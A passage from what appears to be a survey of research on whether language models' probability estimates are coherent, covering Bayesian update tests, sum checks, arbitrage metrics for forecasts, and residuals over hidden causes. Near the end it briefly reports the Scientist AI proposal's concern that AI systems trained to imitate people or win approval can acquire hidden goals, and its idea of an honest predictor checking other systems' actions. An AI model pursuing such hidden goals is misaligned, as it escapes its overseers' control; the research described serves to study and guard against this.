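log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

The left side is the observed update and the right side is the expected one. Their correlation over many examples is the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. Imran and colleagues measured it on 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and preceding conversation, using models from five families with up to about 15 billion parameters. The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5, and correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of model size.

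Even the largest models updated too little. The largest Qwen model's updates were on average 0.48 times the expected size. At that rate, evidence four times as likely under Austen as under Shakespeare would only roughly double the odds on Austen, when it should quadruple them. The model's updates went in the expected direction 76% of the time.

A correlation can hide such errors, since a model that always updated half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues chose it because the alternative, the average squared residual, would give a perfect score of zero to a model that assigns every token the same probability. Like the Martingale Score, the coefficient is used to compare models rather than single answers.

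The test also assumes that the order of the two sentences carries no information about the speaker. The evidence comes after the author's name when we calculate P(x | c), but before it when we calculate P(c | x). These are different texts, and a coherent model of text may give them different probabilities. Bayes' rule applies only if we make this assumption and read the probabilities as beliefs about the speaker.

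Later studies suggest that coherence depends on how a model reaches its answer. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained probes to read beliefs about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy, from the activations of three models playing games. These beliefs were usually more accurate than the ones the models stated, but the way they were updated drifted from Bayes' rule as the games went on. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models on a version of Twenty Questions. Without reasoning, the models' updates were inconsistent with their own probabilities, but reasoning strongly reduced this inconsistency in all three models tested.

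The order of the questions can also create or remove a residual. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one of two hospital workers was a doctor and the other a nurse, and that one of them had performed surgery. The models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, so by Bayes' rule the worker who operated had to be the doctor. Claude gave this conclusion a probability of 100% every time when it estimated that share first, but a median of 95% when it estimated the share last.

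## Stated probabilities and forecasts for logically related events

The simplest way to look for incoherence is to ask a model for the probabilities of several related events and check whether the answers are consistent. This works with any model that can write a number, including those whose developers keep the logits private. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 the kind of test that psychologists had already used on people.

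### Sums that should be zero

The test used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. For each pair A and B, the researchers asked separately for the probability of A, of B, of both, of either, and of each without the other. They then combined the answers into eight sums that are zero for any coherent forecaster. Two of them are

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

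P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

In people, the first sum, which has as many plus terms as minus terms, averages close to zero. The second has one extra plus term and averages above zero, and sums with two extra plus terms deviate about twice as far from zero. All four models showed this pattern, with smaller deviations in the larger models.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. People's answers show the same pattern.

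### The Bayesian sampler

To explain both patterns, Zhu and Griffiths turn to the Bayesian sampler, a theory of human judgment. It assumes that a forecaster has a coherent probability θ for each event but cannot read it off directly. The forecaster instead imagines N cases and counts the number x in which the event happens. A prior belief then pulls the estimate towards 0.5, as if the forecaster had seen β extra cases with the event and β without it. The answer is (x + β) / (N + 2β), which on average equals

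(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the forecaster's underlying probabilities are exactly right: 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.7 for A or B. The answers will average 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, so the second sum above comes to 0.10 instead of zero. Each term contributes an extra 0.1, and these extras cancel only when the sum has as many plus terms as minus terms. The variance of the answers is Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)², which falls from 0.02 at θ = 0.5 to 0.007 at θ = 0.1 and so produces the upside-down U.

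On this account, a forecaster can know the right probabilities and still give incoherent answers. Reversing the formula would recover the underlying value, since (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.7. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that adjusting for incoherence in a similar way might make a model's probabilities more accurate without any data on outcomes.

They acknowledge that their results also fit a rival theory, which has no prior but assumes that the forecaster misreads each imagined case with probability d. The average answer is then (1 − 2d)θ + d, which is again 0.8θ + 0.1 when d = 0.1. They prefer the Bayesian sampler because next-token prediction can be described as implicit Bayesian inference. That argument assumes exchangeable data, and they concede that tokens may not be exchangeable.

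The theory also predicts that the answers for an event and its negation add up to 1 on average. In the example, the answers for A and not-A average 0.8θ + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1, which add up to 1. Noise can push the sum for a single pair away from 1, but if the average sum across a model's pairs is above or below 1, something other than a pull towards 0.5 must be responsible.

### Success, failure and stronger evidence

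Newer models' errors do tend to go in one direction. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the chances of success and failure. For 14 models, the two answers added up to more than 100% on average, by 4 to 17 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average total was below 100%, by 5 and 8 points respectively. When the scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it and the excess disappeared.

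Cho and Koshiyama add a model's estimates for success and failure and subtract 100, interpreting a positive result as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Swapping the two estimates leaves the result unchanged, so this measure cannot distinguish optimism from pessimism. They count Claude Haiku 4.5 as optimistic by 6 points, although its estimates averaged 49.8% for success and 56.4% for failure.

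Their data are more useful as evidence that training affects coherence. They compared base models with their chat versions. The total was lower in the chat version for all five Qwen pairs and higher for all four Llama pairs. Knowledge from the original training text is unlikely to explain these opposite shifts.

Five models were also tested on two other rules. Under the conjunction rule, A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone. The models violated this rule on 0% to 10% of the English items. Under the dose-response rule, a probability should move in only one direction as the evidence gets stronger, so a student's chance of passing should rise with each additional sign of good preparation. The models reversed the order in 28% to 33% of cases.

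The two rates measure different kinds of failure. Coherent answers always obey the conjunction rule, but they have to obey the dose-response rule only if each step really is stronger evidence. The test's designers judged which evidence was stronger, so some reversals may be disagreements with that judgment.

### How the readout creates incoherence

Researchers must choose a *readout*, a way of obtaining a model's probability for an event, because the model does not store that probability in any single place. *Beyond Calibration* shows how much this choice matters. The study used 160 items, each with three mutually exclusive labels. In most items, the labels are that one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

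They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with downloadable weights. For Qwen they used two readouts: the probability of "yes" as the first token of the answer, and a probability that the model wrote out. The table covers 480 pairs of a statement and its negation:

| Readout | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average of the sum minus 1 | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
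|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written | 0.122 | +0.054 | 47 | 10 |

Random variation between repeated requests would account for a distance of only about 0.013 in Jev's case.

The two Qwen readouts come from the same network but err in opposite directions, so at least some of the incoherence must arise in the step from the network's internal state to an answer. The first-token readout gave the label for "implies" an average probability of 0.11 and its negation only 0.42. The written readout's 960 answers took only eight distinct values, and 70% of them were 0.05 or 0.95. A model that wrote only those two numbers would either satisfy the negation rule exactly or miss it by 0.9. Accordingly, Qwen's written answers had fewer misses larger than 0.1 than Jev's did, but those misses were much larger.

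Jev's answers fit the Bayesian sampler for two of the three wordings. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, so each label averaged 0.38 instead of one third. A pull towards 0.5 strong enough to cause this would lower the average for "one of the other two labels" from 0.667 to 0.620, and Jev's average was 0.624. But Jev averaged 0.674 for "not this label", which describes the same event. The theory does not fit Qwen's first-token readout, whose averages were too low for all three wordings.

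If the size of the residual depends mainly on the wording or the readout, a detector based on residuals will flag certain types of question whether or not the model knows the answer. Jev's residuals were related to its uncertainty. They averaged 0.142 when its probability for a label was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, so they partly repeat what its confidence already shows. Qwen's first-token residuals did not shrink as its confidence rose.

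Ku and colleagues describe the underlying problem using cognitive science's distinction between competence (what a system can do) and performance (what it does in a particular test). The phrasing of a question can cause a failure in performance.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) report in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that common methods of reducing calibration error left violations of the probability rules unchanged. The models they tested also gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time.

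### Asking about events together or separately

Incoherence also depends on whether the model sees the related questions together. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, about 14 related events concerning a stock's next-day return, using a separate session for each. In one case it gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave their combined range 0.8167. When all 14 questions were in one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished.

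In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models forecast the possible outcomes of an event, and most did very well on two tests of consistency. However, a model that sees all the questions together can adjust its numbers until they add up, whether or not they are accurate, so a consistency check reveals more when the questions are asked separately. Jev was an exception, with a negation residual of 0.064 whether the ten questions about an item came in one request or in ten.

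Random variation explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar repeated each question five times, and 95% of the answers were identical every time. Context had a much larger effect. Incoherence rose when the prompt included either a relevant news headline or an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

### Ten checks for forecasters

Paleka and colleagues built the most extensive test of this kind for forecasts of real events. They used 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. The events all took place after the models' training data ended, but the answers were known by the time of the study.

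GPT-4o then turned these questions into groups with a known logical relation. For example, it could combine "Will the United States pass this law?" and "Will Canada adopt this policy?" into a third question asking whether both would happen. A second step rejected groups whose questions did not have the intended relation. There were ten kinds of group, each with its own rule, and 500 groups of each kind. The forecasters were built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, and answered each question separately.

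Paleka and colleagues measured violations of different rules as a guaranteed betting profit so that they could compare them. They imagined a logarithmic market maker, which changes its price as a trader buys or sells, because a forecaster selling tickets at fixed prices would let the trader buy any number of them and make unlimited profit. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q earns log(q/p) if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not. The *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

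For an event with forecast a and its negation with forecast b, this profit is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For forecasts of 0.7 that a bill will pass and 0.5 that it will fail, the two square roots are 0.592 and 0.387. They add up to 0.979, which gives a profit of 0.043. The trader earns it by moving the prices to 0.604 and 0.396:

| | Profit on "pass" | Profit on "fail" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
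| The bill passes | −0.147 | +0.190 | 0.043 |
| The bill fails | +0.277 | −0.234 | 0.043 |

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation just reach this threshold. The metric is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but they allow a profit of 0.057. The first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event will not happen, which is 11 times the 1% chance given by the second.

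By this standard, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed 58% of the negation checks based on website questions and 52% of those based on news questions.

### Which violations go with inaccurate forecasters

The table shows how strongly the average profit on each check correlated with the Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

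| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
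| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | The law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

These correlations run across forecasters, so they do not show which of a forecaster's answers are wrong.

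The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions, while most of the others were unreliable. On news questions, forecasters with larger negation violations were, if anything, more accurate. The highest correlation is probably somewhat inflated by chance, because there were so many correlations and so few forecasters. A second metric, which compares each violation with the random error of a forecaster that simulates the future many times, gave higher correlations for all checks combined, 0.85 and 0.66.

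Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that general ability explains part of the relationship. Error rates on MMLU, a set of exam questions, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 for website questions and 0.38 for news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for the arbitrage metric. The researchers also released 3,000 groups of questions about events up to 2028, for forecasts that nobody can score yet.

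### Adjusting forecasts to remove the arbitrage

The trader's new prices are a coherent set of forecasts, so Paleka and colleagues tried using them as an improved forecast. Their *ArbitrageForecaster* takes a question, writes a related one, asks the model both, and returns the adjusted probability for the original question, which is 0.604 in the bill example.

This procedure doesn't guarantee coherence, because it adjusts each question's forecast against that of its own partner. Suppose a model gives a question a probability of 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. Adjusting the first forecast against the second gives about 0.55, and adjusting the second against the third gives about 0.65, so the first two are still 0.1 apart. Repeating the adjustment can reduce such gaps, and the researchers tried up to four rounds with GPT-4o mini.

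The adjustment made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it used, especially negation, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other rules or their accuracy.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of a stronger forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search. They started with 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test. To each question they added its negation, a chain of broader or narrower events and, where possible, a full set of alternative outcomes, making groups of about seven questions. GPT-5.1's probabilities for a question and its negation typically added up to about 0.2 more or less than 1.

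They compared several ways to repair incoherent forecasts. One, projection, replaces a group's forecasts with the nearest coherent set. In another, they gave GPT-5.1 the forecasts and the rules and asked it to reconcile them. For their own method, they fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to produce new forecasts from all the forecasts in a group and GPT-5.1's reasoning. The training rewarded accuracy on past questions and penalised incoherence and large departures from the original forecasts.

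| Method | Change in Brier score (%) | Change in violations of sums to 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8 | −100 |
| GPT-5.1 reconciles the forecasts | +4.0 | −100 |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6 | −42 |
| Fine-tuned model | −9.3 | −86 |
| Fine-tuned, no penalty for incoherence | −9.7 | −52 |
| Fine-tuned, no access to the reasoning | −2.7 | −82 |
| Fine-tuned, repeats instead of related questions | −8.9 | −58 |

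Making forecasts more coherent did not reliably make them more accurate. The two methods that removed every violation improved accuracy only a little or made it worse. Within the fine-tuned versions, the penalty for incoherence made forecasts more coherent but not more accurate. Seeing related questions made no significant difference to accuracy compared with seeing ten attempts at the same question. Removing the reasoning had a far larger effect, reducing the improvement in the Brier score from 9.3% to 2.7%. Yuan and colleagues stress that improving both coherence and accuracy requires all the parts of their method, but most of the gain in accuracy appears to come from learning how to weigh GPT-5.1's arguments. The simple average of ten forecasts was also not significantly less accurate than their method.

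### Why coherent adjustments can fail

Projection treats every forecast in a group as equally reliable. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so the forecasts are incoherent, and projection changes both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and projection makes it worse, but the combined squared error still falls, as the dominance theorem guarantees.

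The related forecasts may also be worse than the original. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. Adjusting an original forecast towards the one implied by the negated question therefore brings in a less accurate estimate, although averaging the two can still help if their errors differ.

Averaging ten forecasts reduced the squared error in negation sums by 76%, but in sums over three or more outcomes by only 21%. The Bayesian sampler theory predicts such a difference. Under that theory, negation sums differ from 1 only because of noise, which averaging removes, whereas the probabilities of several outcomes add up to more than 1 even on average.

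The theory also suggests moving forecasts away from 0.5 to undo the pull of the prior. Yuan and colleagues tested a standard correction that does this by multiplying the log-odds by about 1.73. It worsened the Brier score by 1.7% and increased the squared error in the negation sums by 61%. Incoherence alone is evidently not a reason to make forecasts more extreme, although a smaller correction might have done better.

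Projection can raise accuracy for one rule and lower it for another. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), projecting a base model's probabilities raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. Suppose a true statement gets a probability of 0.55 and its paraphrase gets 0.35. Projection moves both to 0.45, so the one correct judgment becomes wrong. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* also cautions against reading too much into the greater coherence of larger models, because some of it came from answers that were more confident but uninformative.

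## The law of total probability over a hidden cause

In most of the tests so far, the questions name every event that matters. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash asks about events that depend on something the model has to infer, such as whether a newspaper is reliable, and checks the answers against the law of total probability. Each problem also has an exact correct probability, so the study can compare the residual on each problem with the error of the answer, whereas a forecasting study can compare a forecast only with the outcome, 1 or 0.

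### Five questions about one problem

The textile-plant problem shows how the test works. According to the prompt, claims of this kind are true 30% of the time and 65% of news sources are careful. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt also gives the past records of three sources. One of them now reports that the plant will close, and the other two, including the Vigoum Gazette, report that it will stay open.

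The model answers five questions, each in a separate session so that it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. It estimates the chance of closure, then the chances that the Gazette is careful and that it is careless. It also estimates the chance of closure assuming a reliable check has shown the Gazette to be careful, and again assuming it is careless. As before, the correct answers to the last four questions combine to 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which is also the correct answer to the first. A hidden cause with K possible states takes 1 + 2K questions.

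Potash calls the figure calculated from the last four answers the model's *decomposition*. The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the decomposition. A model that answered 0.35 directly but got the other four questions right would have a residual of about 0.2. Because the model supplies every term, a residual too large to come from rounding proves that its answers are incoherent. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so Potash raises values below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers values above 0.99 to 0.99.

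In a second kind of problem, the model is given an inspection log with evidence about which of three faults a machine has, and is asked whether the machine will fail within 30 days. A third kind comes from HoVer, a collection of claims that are true only if several linked facts all hold, such as where a publisher has its headquarters and which authors it publishes. Potash had a language model replace the real names with invented ones so that the tested models could not answer from memory. Each of these three kinds has a version with every number given and a verbal version with words such as "usually". A fourth kind, about the effect of an action, always includes the numbers.

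Seven models answered questions about 90 problems of the first three kinds. Each HoVer problem tests two hidden causes, so each model has 130 residuals.

### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

A model can have a large residual because its answers are unstable, even if they are consistent on average. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that…" and "Estimate the probability that…". If r̄ is the average residual over the three wordings of one problem, and σ² is the variance between wordings, averaged over all problems, then

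persistent residual = √(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

The subtraction allows for the noise that remains in an average of three. If the result is negative, the persistent residual counts as zero.

Suppose a model's residuals on every problem are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. Their average is 0.1 and their variance is 0.09. Noise alone would typically give a squared average of 0.03, more than the observed 0.01, so there is no sign of persistent incoherence. If the residuals are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 instead, the average is 0.5 and almost all of it is persistent. Potash asked each wording only once, so σ² includes random variation between runs as well as the effect of wording.

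The results are in log-odds. An asterisk means that the 95% interval for the persistent residual excludes zero.

| Model | Mean size of residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise (σ) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
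| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 | 1,100 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer and the decomposition differ by less than 2 percentage points on average. The gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 is about 6 points. DeepSeek is nearly exact on most problems and far off on a few. Its persistent residual is therefore larger than its mean residual, because the persistent measure squares the residuals and so gives large ones more weight.

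Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but Gemini's persistent residual is more than twice GLM's. Averaging over several wordings should therefore remove most of GLM's incoherence but leave much of Gemini's. The evidence for this difference is weak, since the persistent figures come from only 83 of the 130 cases and the two models' intervals overlap.

A fixed correction would not help much either. Haiku's direct answers average 0.14 above its decompositions and Gemini's average 0.11 below, but in both models the gap varies much more than that from problem to problem. On HoVer problems, a direct answer above the decomposition could mean the model overestimates the chance that several facts all hold. Gemini's gap on these problems goes the other way, so this pattern is not general to language models.

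The amount of reasoning did not predict coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, but the seven models come from six developers, were trained differently and did not all run at the same effort setting. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of the same problem within each model. Wordings that led to more reasoning did not produce more or less coherent answers, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. All seven models reasoned before answering, so this does not contradict the finding in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models are more consistent with reasoning than without it.

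### The battery problem

The fourth kind of problem produced two especially clear failures. In one problem, a laboratory has recorded 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians charged each battery slowly or fast, and the table shows how many kept more than 80% of their capacity:

| | Slow charging | Fast charging |
|---|---|---|
| Older line | 110 of 139 | 3 of 23 |
| Newer line | 22 of 57 | 36 of 81 |
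| Both lines | 132 of 196 | 39 of 104 |

The models had to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. The recorded rate for slow charging, 132/196 = 0.6735, is too high, because technicians used slow charging mostly on batteries from the older line, which did much better with it. The older line made 54% of all the batteries but 71% of the slowly charged ones. The correct answer weights the two lines by their shares of all the batteries:

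0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605

This calculation, called the back-door adjustment, applies the law of total probability to an action. It needs the causal premise, given in the prompt, that the production line is the only factor that affected both the charging method and the result.

DeepSeek answered 0.6735. For fast charging, GLM answered 0.375, the recorded rate of 39/104, when the correct answer was 0.275. Both models gave the right share for each line and the right success rate for each combination of line and charging method, so their decompositions were exactly right and their residuals of 0.30 and 0.46 came entirely from their direct answers.

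The residual revealed these mistakes only because the component answers did not contain them. If DeepSeek had also weighted the lines by their shares of the slowly charged batteries, its decomposition would have been 139/196 × 110/139 + 57/196 × 22/57 = 132/196, and the residual would have been zero. Of the 70 residuals on problems of this kind, the other 68 were at most 0.01.

### Whether a large residual marks a wrong answer

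Potash concludes that residuals can flag unreliable answers. In every model, the rank correlation between the residual's size and the direct answer's error is clearly positive. The average error is 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual is above 0.5 as when the residual is at most 0.1.

| Model | Rank correlation | Mean error, residual at most 0.1 | Mean error, residual above 0.5 | Cases above 0.5, out of 130 | Their share of the model's total error |
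|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 | 44% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 | 44% |

The error ratios for GPT and Opus are based on two and four cases, too few to support any conclusion. The last column, calculated from the study's other averages, shows that checking every case with a residual above 0.5 would cover 44% of Haiku's total error but only 3% of GPT's. GPT's total error is about two thirds of Haiku's, but most of it is in cases with small residuals. Checking only cases above a fixed threshold therefore covers much less of the error in a more coherent model.

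Some of the correlation is arithmetic, as Potash acknowledges, because the triangle inequality rules out a large gap between two accurate estimates. If the direct answer and the decomposition had independent, normally distributed errors with the same spread, the rank correlation between the residual and the direct answer's error would be about 0.37, not far below Haiku's 0.40. Residuals can still be useful, since the errors found this way are real. But the same arithmetic applies to any two estimates of the same probability, including answers to one question in two wordings. The extra questions about a hidden cause are worth asking only if they find errors that repeating the original question would miss.

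Differences between kinds of problem could also produce the correlation. Averaged over the seven models, the residual is about 0.13 on problems that state every number and 0.29 on verbal ones, while the direct answer's error rises from 0.09 to 0.69. If all 50 cases with stated numbers had smaller residuals and smaller errors than all 80 verbal cases, the rank correlation would be 0.71 even with no relation within either group. The real groups overlap, but 0.71 is higher than any observed correlation. The residual might therefore track error partly because it is larger on verbal problems, which a user can identify without asking extra questions.

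Potash does not report the correlation within each kind of problem. When the prompt states every number, error and residual are probably correlated, because a model that calculates correctly has neither, while a mistake in one answer usually creates a residual. The correlation is less clear for the verbal problems, because Potash calculates their correct answers from hidden numbers. A model that takes "usually" to mean 70% when the hidden figure is 85% can be coherent and still count as wrong.

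The component answers also suggest that difficulty plays a part. In Gemini's strongly incoherent cases, the direct answer tends to be the worse of the two estimates, but Gemini's probabilities for the hidden states are also less accurate, with an average error of 0.88 compared with 0.37 in the coherent cases. These problems seem to be harder for Gemini throughout, although the component errors may also have contributed to the residuals.

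The study does not compare the residual with other warning signs, such as the model's stated confidence or the variation between wordings. Potash measured that variation, but used it to separate noise from persistent incoherence rather than to predict errors. *Beyond Calibration* controlled for confidence and random variation between repeated requests, but only to check that Jev was more coherent than Qwen on the negation rule. A fair comparison would also allow each method the same number of questions. Computing a residual takes five questions when the hidden cause has two states and seven when it has three. A user could instead spend those questions asking for the direct answer repeatedly, use the spread as a warning sign, and average the answers.

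A warning does not show how to correct the answer. The decomposition is closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing every direct answer with the decomposition would reduce the average error for only three models, by at most 0.07. In strongly incoherent cases, the decomposition is closer 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% for Haiku. A user would need problems with known answers to learn which estimate to trust.

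### Why ordinary training leaves inconsistencies

The models in these experiments were not specifically trained to make their probabilities agree, and next-token prediction can reward disagreement. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proves this for a simple case. Suppose that half the writers in a training corpus assert a claim, half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. If 70% of the texts in the first style come from writers who assert the claim, an ideal model gives the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is in that style. In the other style, it gives 0.3. Both are correct predictions of the text, so more data or a larger model would not close the gap. But someone who asks a question in the first style has given no evidence that the claim is true.

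The Scientist AI proposal is meant to separate what people write from what is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true but has no goals of its own. They are mainly concerned with safety, and argue that systems trained to imitate people or win approval can acquire hidden goals, and that an honest Predictor could check the actions of other AI systems for possible harm.

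The Predictor's training data would record most text as something that a particular source said. For example, the data might record that a flat-earth society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The society did make this claim, but whether the claim is true remains a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from the rest of the data. The truth of a claim can serve as a hidden cause that helps explain why people make it.

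The Predictor can answer a question in two ways. It can give a probability directly, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be fast but possibly incoherent. Or a second model, the Explainer, can propose hidden statements that bear on the question. In the textile-plant problem, one such statement might be "The Gazette is a careful source". The Predictor then estimates how likely these statements are and how likely the answer is in each case, and the system averages the results. The two routes should agree by the law of total probability, so Potash treats the test as a check of how close current models already come to this consistency.

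Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero only when every answer equals the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a chosen prior and the data. They argue that such a loss would penalise inconsistent probabilities among the hidden statements. An explanation that sounded plausible but did not support its conclusion would therefore raise the loss. Consistency cannot be the whole objective, because even very inaccurate probabilities can be coherent. The prior and the data have to determine which coherent set is right. The paper does not test a trained Predictor, and Potash's results for ordinary models cannot show whether the training would work.

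### Experiments in training against incoherence

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* provides some evidence from small language models. A simulated trader looks for bets that guarantee a profit given the model's probabilities, and training penalises the model for that profit. This reduced violations of the negation rule by a factor of about 100. It also reduced violations of a more complex rule that the training had not used.

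However, half the runs ended in uninformative answers. For example, a model that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 satisfies the negation rule. Adding a calibration term to the training loss prevented this without reducing task accuracy. On negation, the calibration term alone reduced violations by a factor of about 2.4.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, almost all the measured incoherence disappeared, but the model was also nearly certain of most of its answers. The training did not reduce factual hallucinations. A model that is certain of a falsehood and certain that its negation is false has a residual of zero, so its residuals would not reveal the error.

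A residual can warn of a mistake because a mistake often disturbs one answer more than another. Training that rewards only agreement can make the answers agree without correcting the mistake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the Scientist AI proposal, describes the general problem as Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Keeping some identities out of training would offer limited protection, since the improvement in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* spread to a rule not used in training.

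Andrews therefore recommends using guaranteed betting losses as a training penalty only alongside other training signals. Training for accuracy can improve coherence without targeting it. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts reduced the guaranteed profit on consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues designed.

### What a residual could reveal after such training

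A Predictor with a training loss of exactly zero would have no residuals, but no real network would reach zero loss. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* distinguishes two kinds of error that limited computing power would leave. In one, the network has found roughly the right theory but has some details wrong, so parts of the theory may be slightly inconsistent with each other. Comparing the direct answer with the average over hidden causes could reveal such an error.

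The comparison would have to allow for sampling error, because the system averages over a limited number of sampled hidden statements. In the textile-plant problem, suppose a perfectly coherent Predictor sampled 25 times whether the Gazette was careful, and averaged the corresponding chances of closure. The result would typically differ from 0.307 by about 0.02, so a gap of that size would not be evidence about the Predictor's quality.

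The other kind of error is to omit a good theory. Suppose a machine has one of three equally likely faults, which give it a 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9 chance of failing within 30 days. The correct chance of failure is 0.5. A Predictor that omits the third fault and gives the other two a probability of 0.5 each would predict 0.3. If the Explainer also proposed only those two faults, the direct and averaged answers would agree, and the residual would be zero. To reveal the mistake, someone would have to propose the missing fault or provide data that the other two could not explain.

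Bengio and colleagues also accept that the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. Better training would then bring both routes closer to the same wrong answer.
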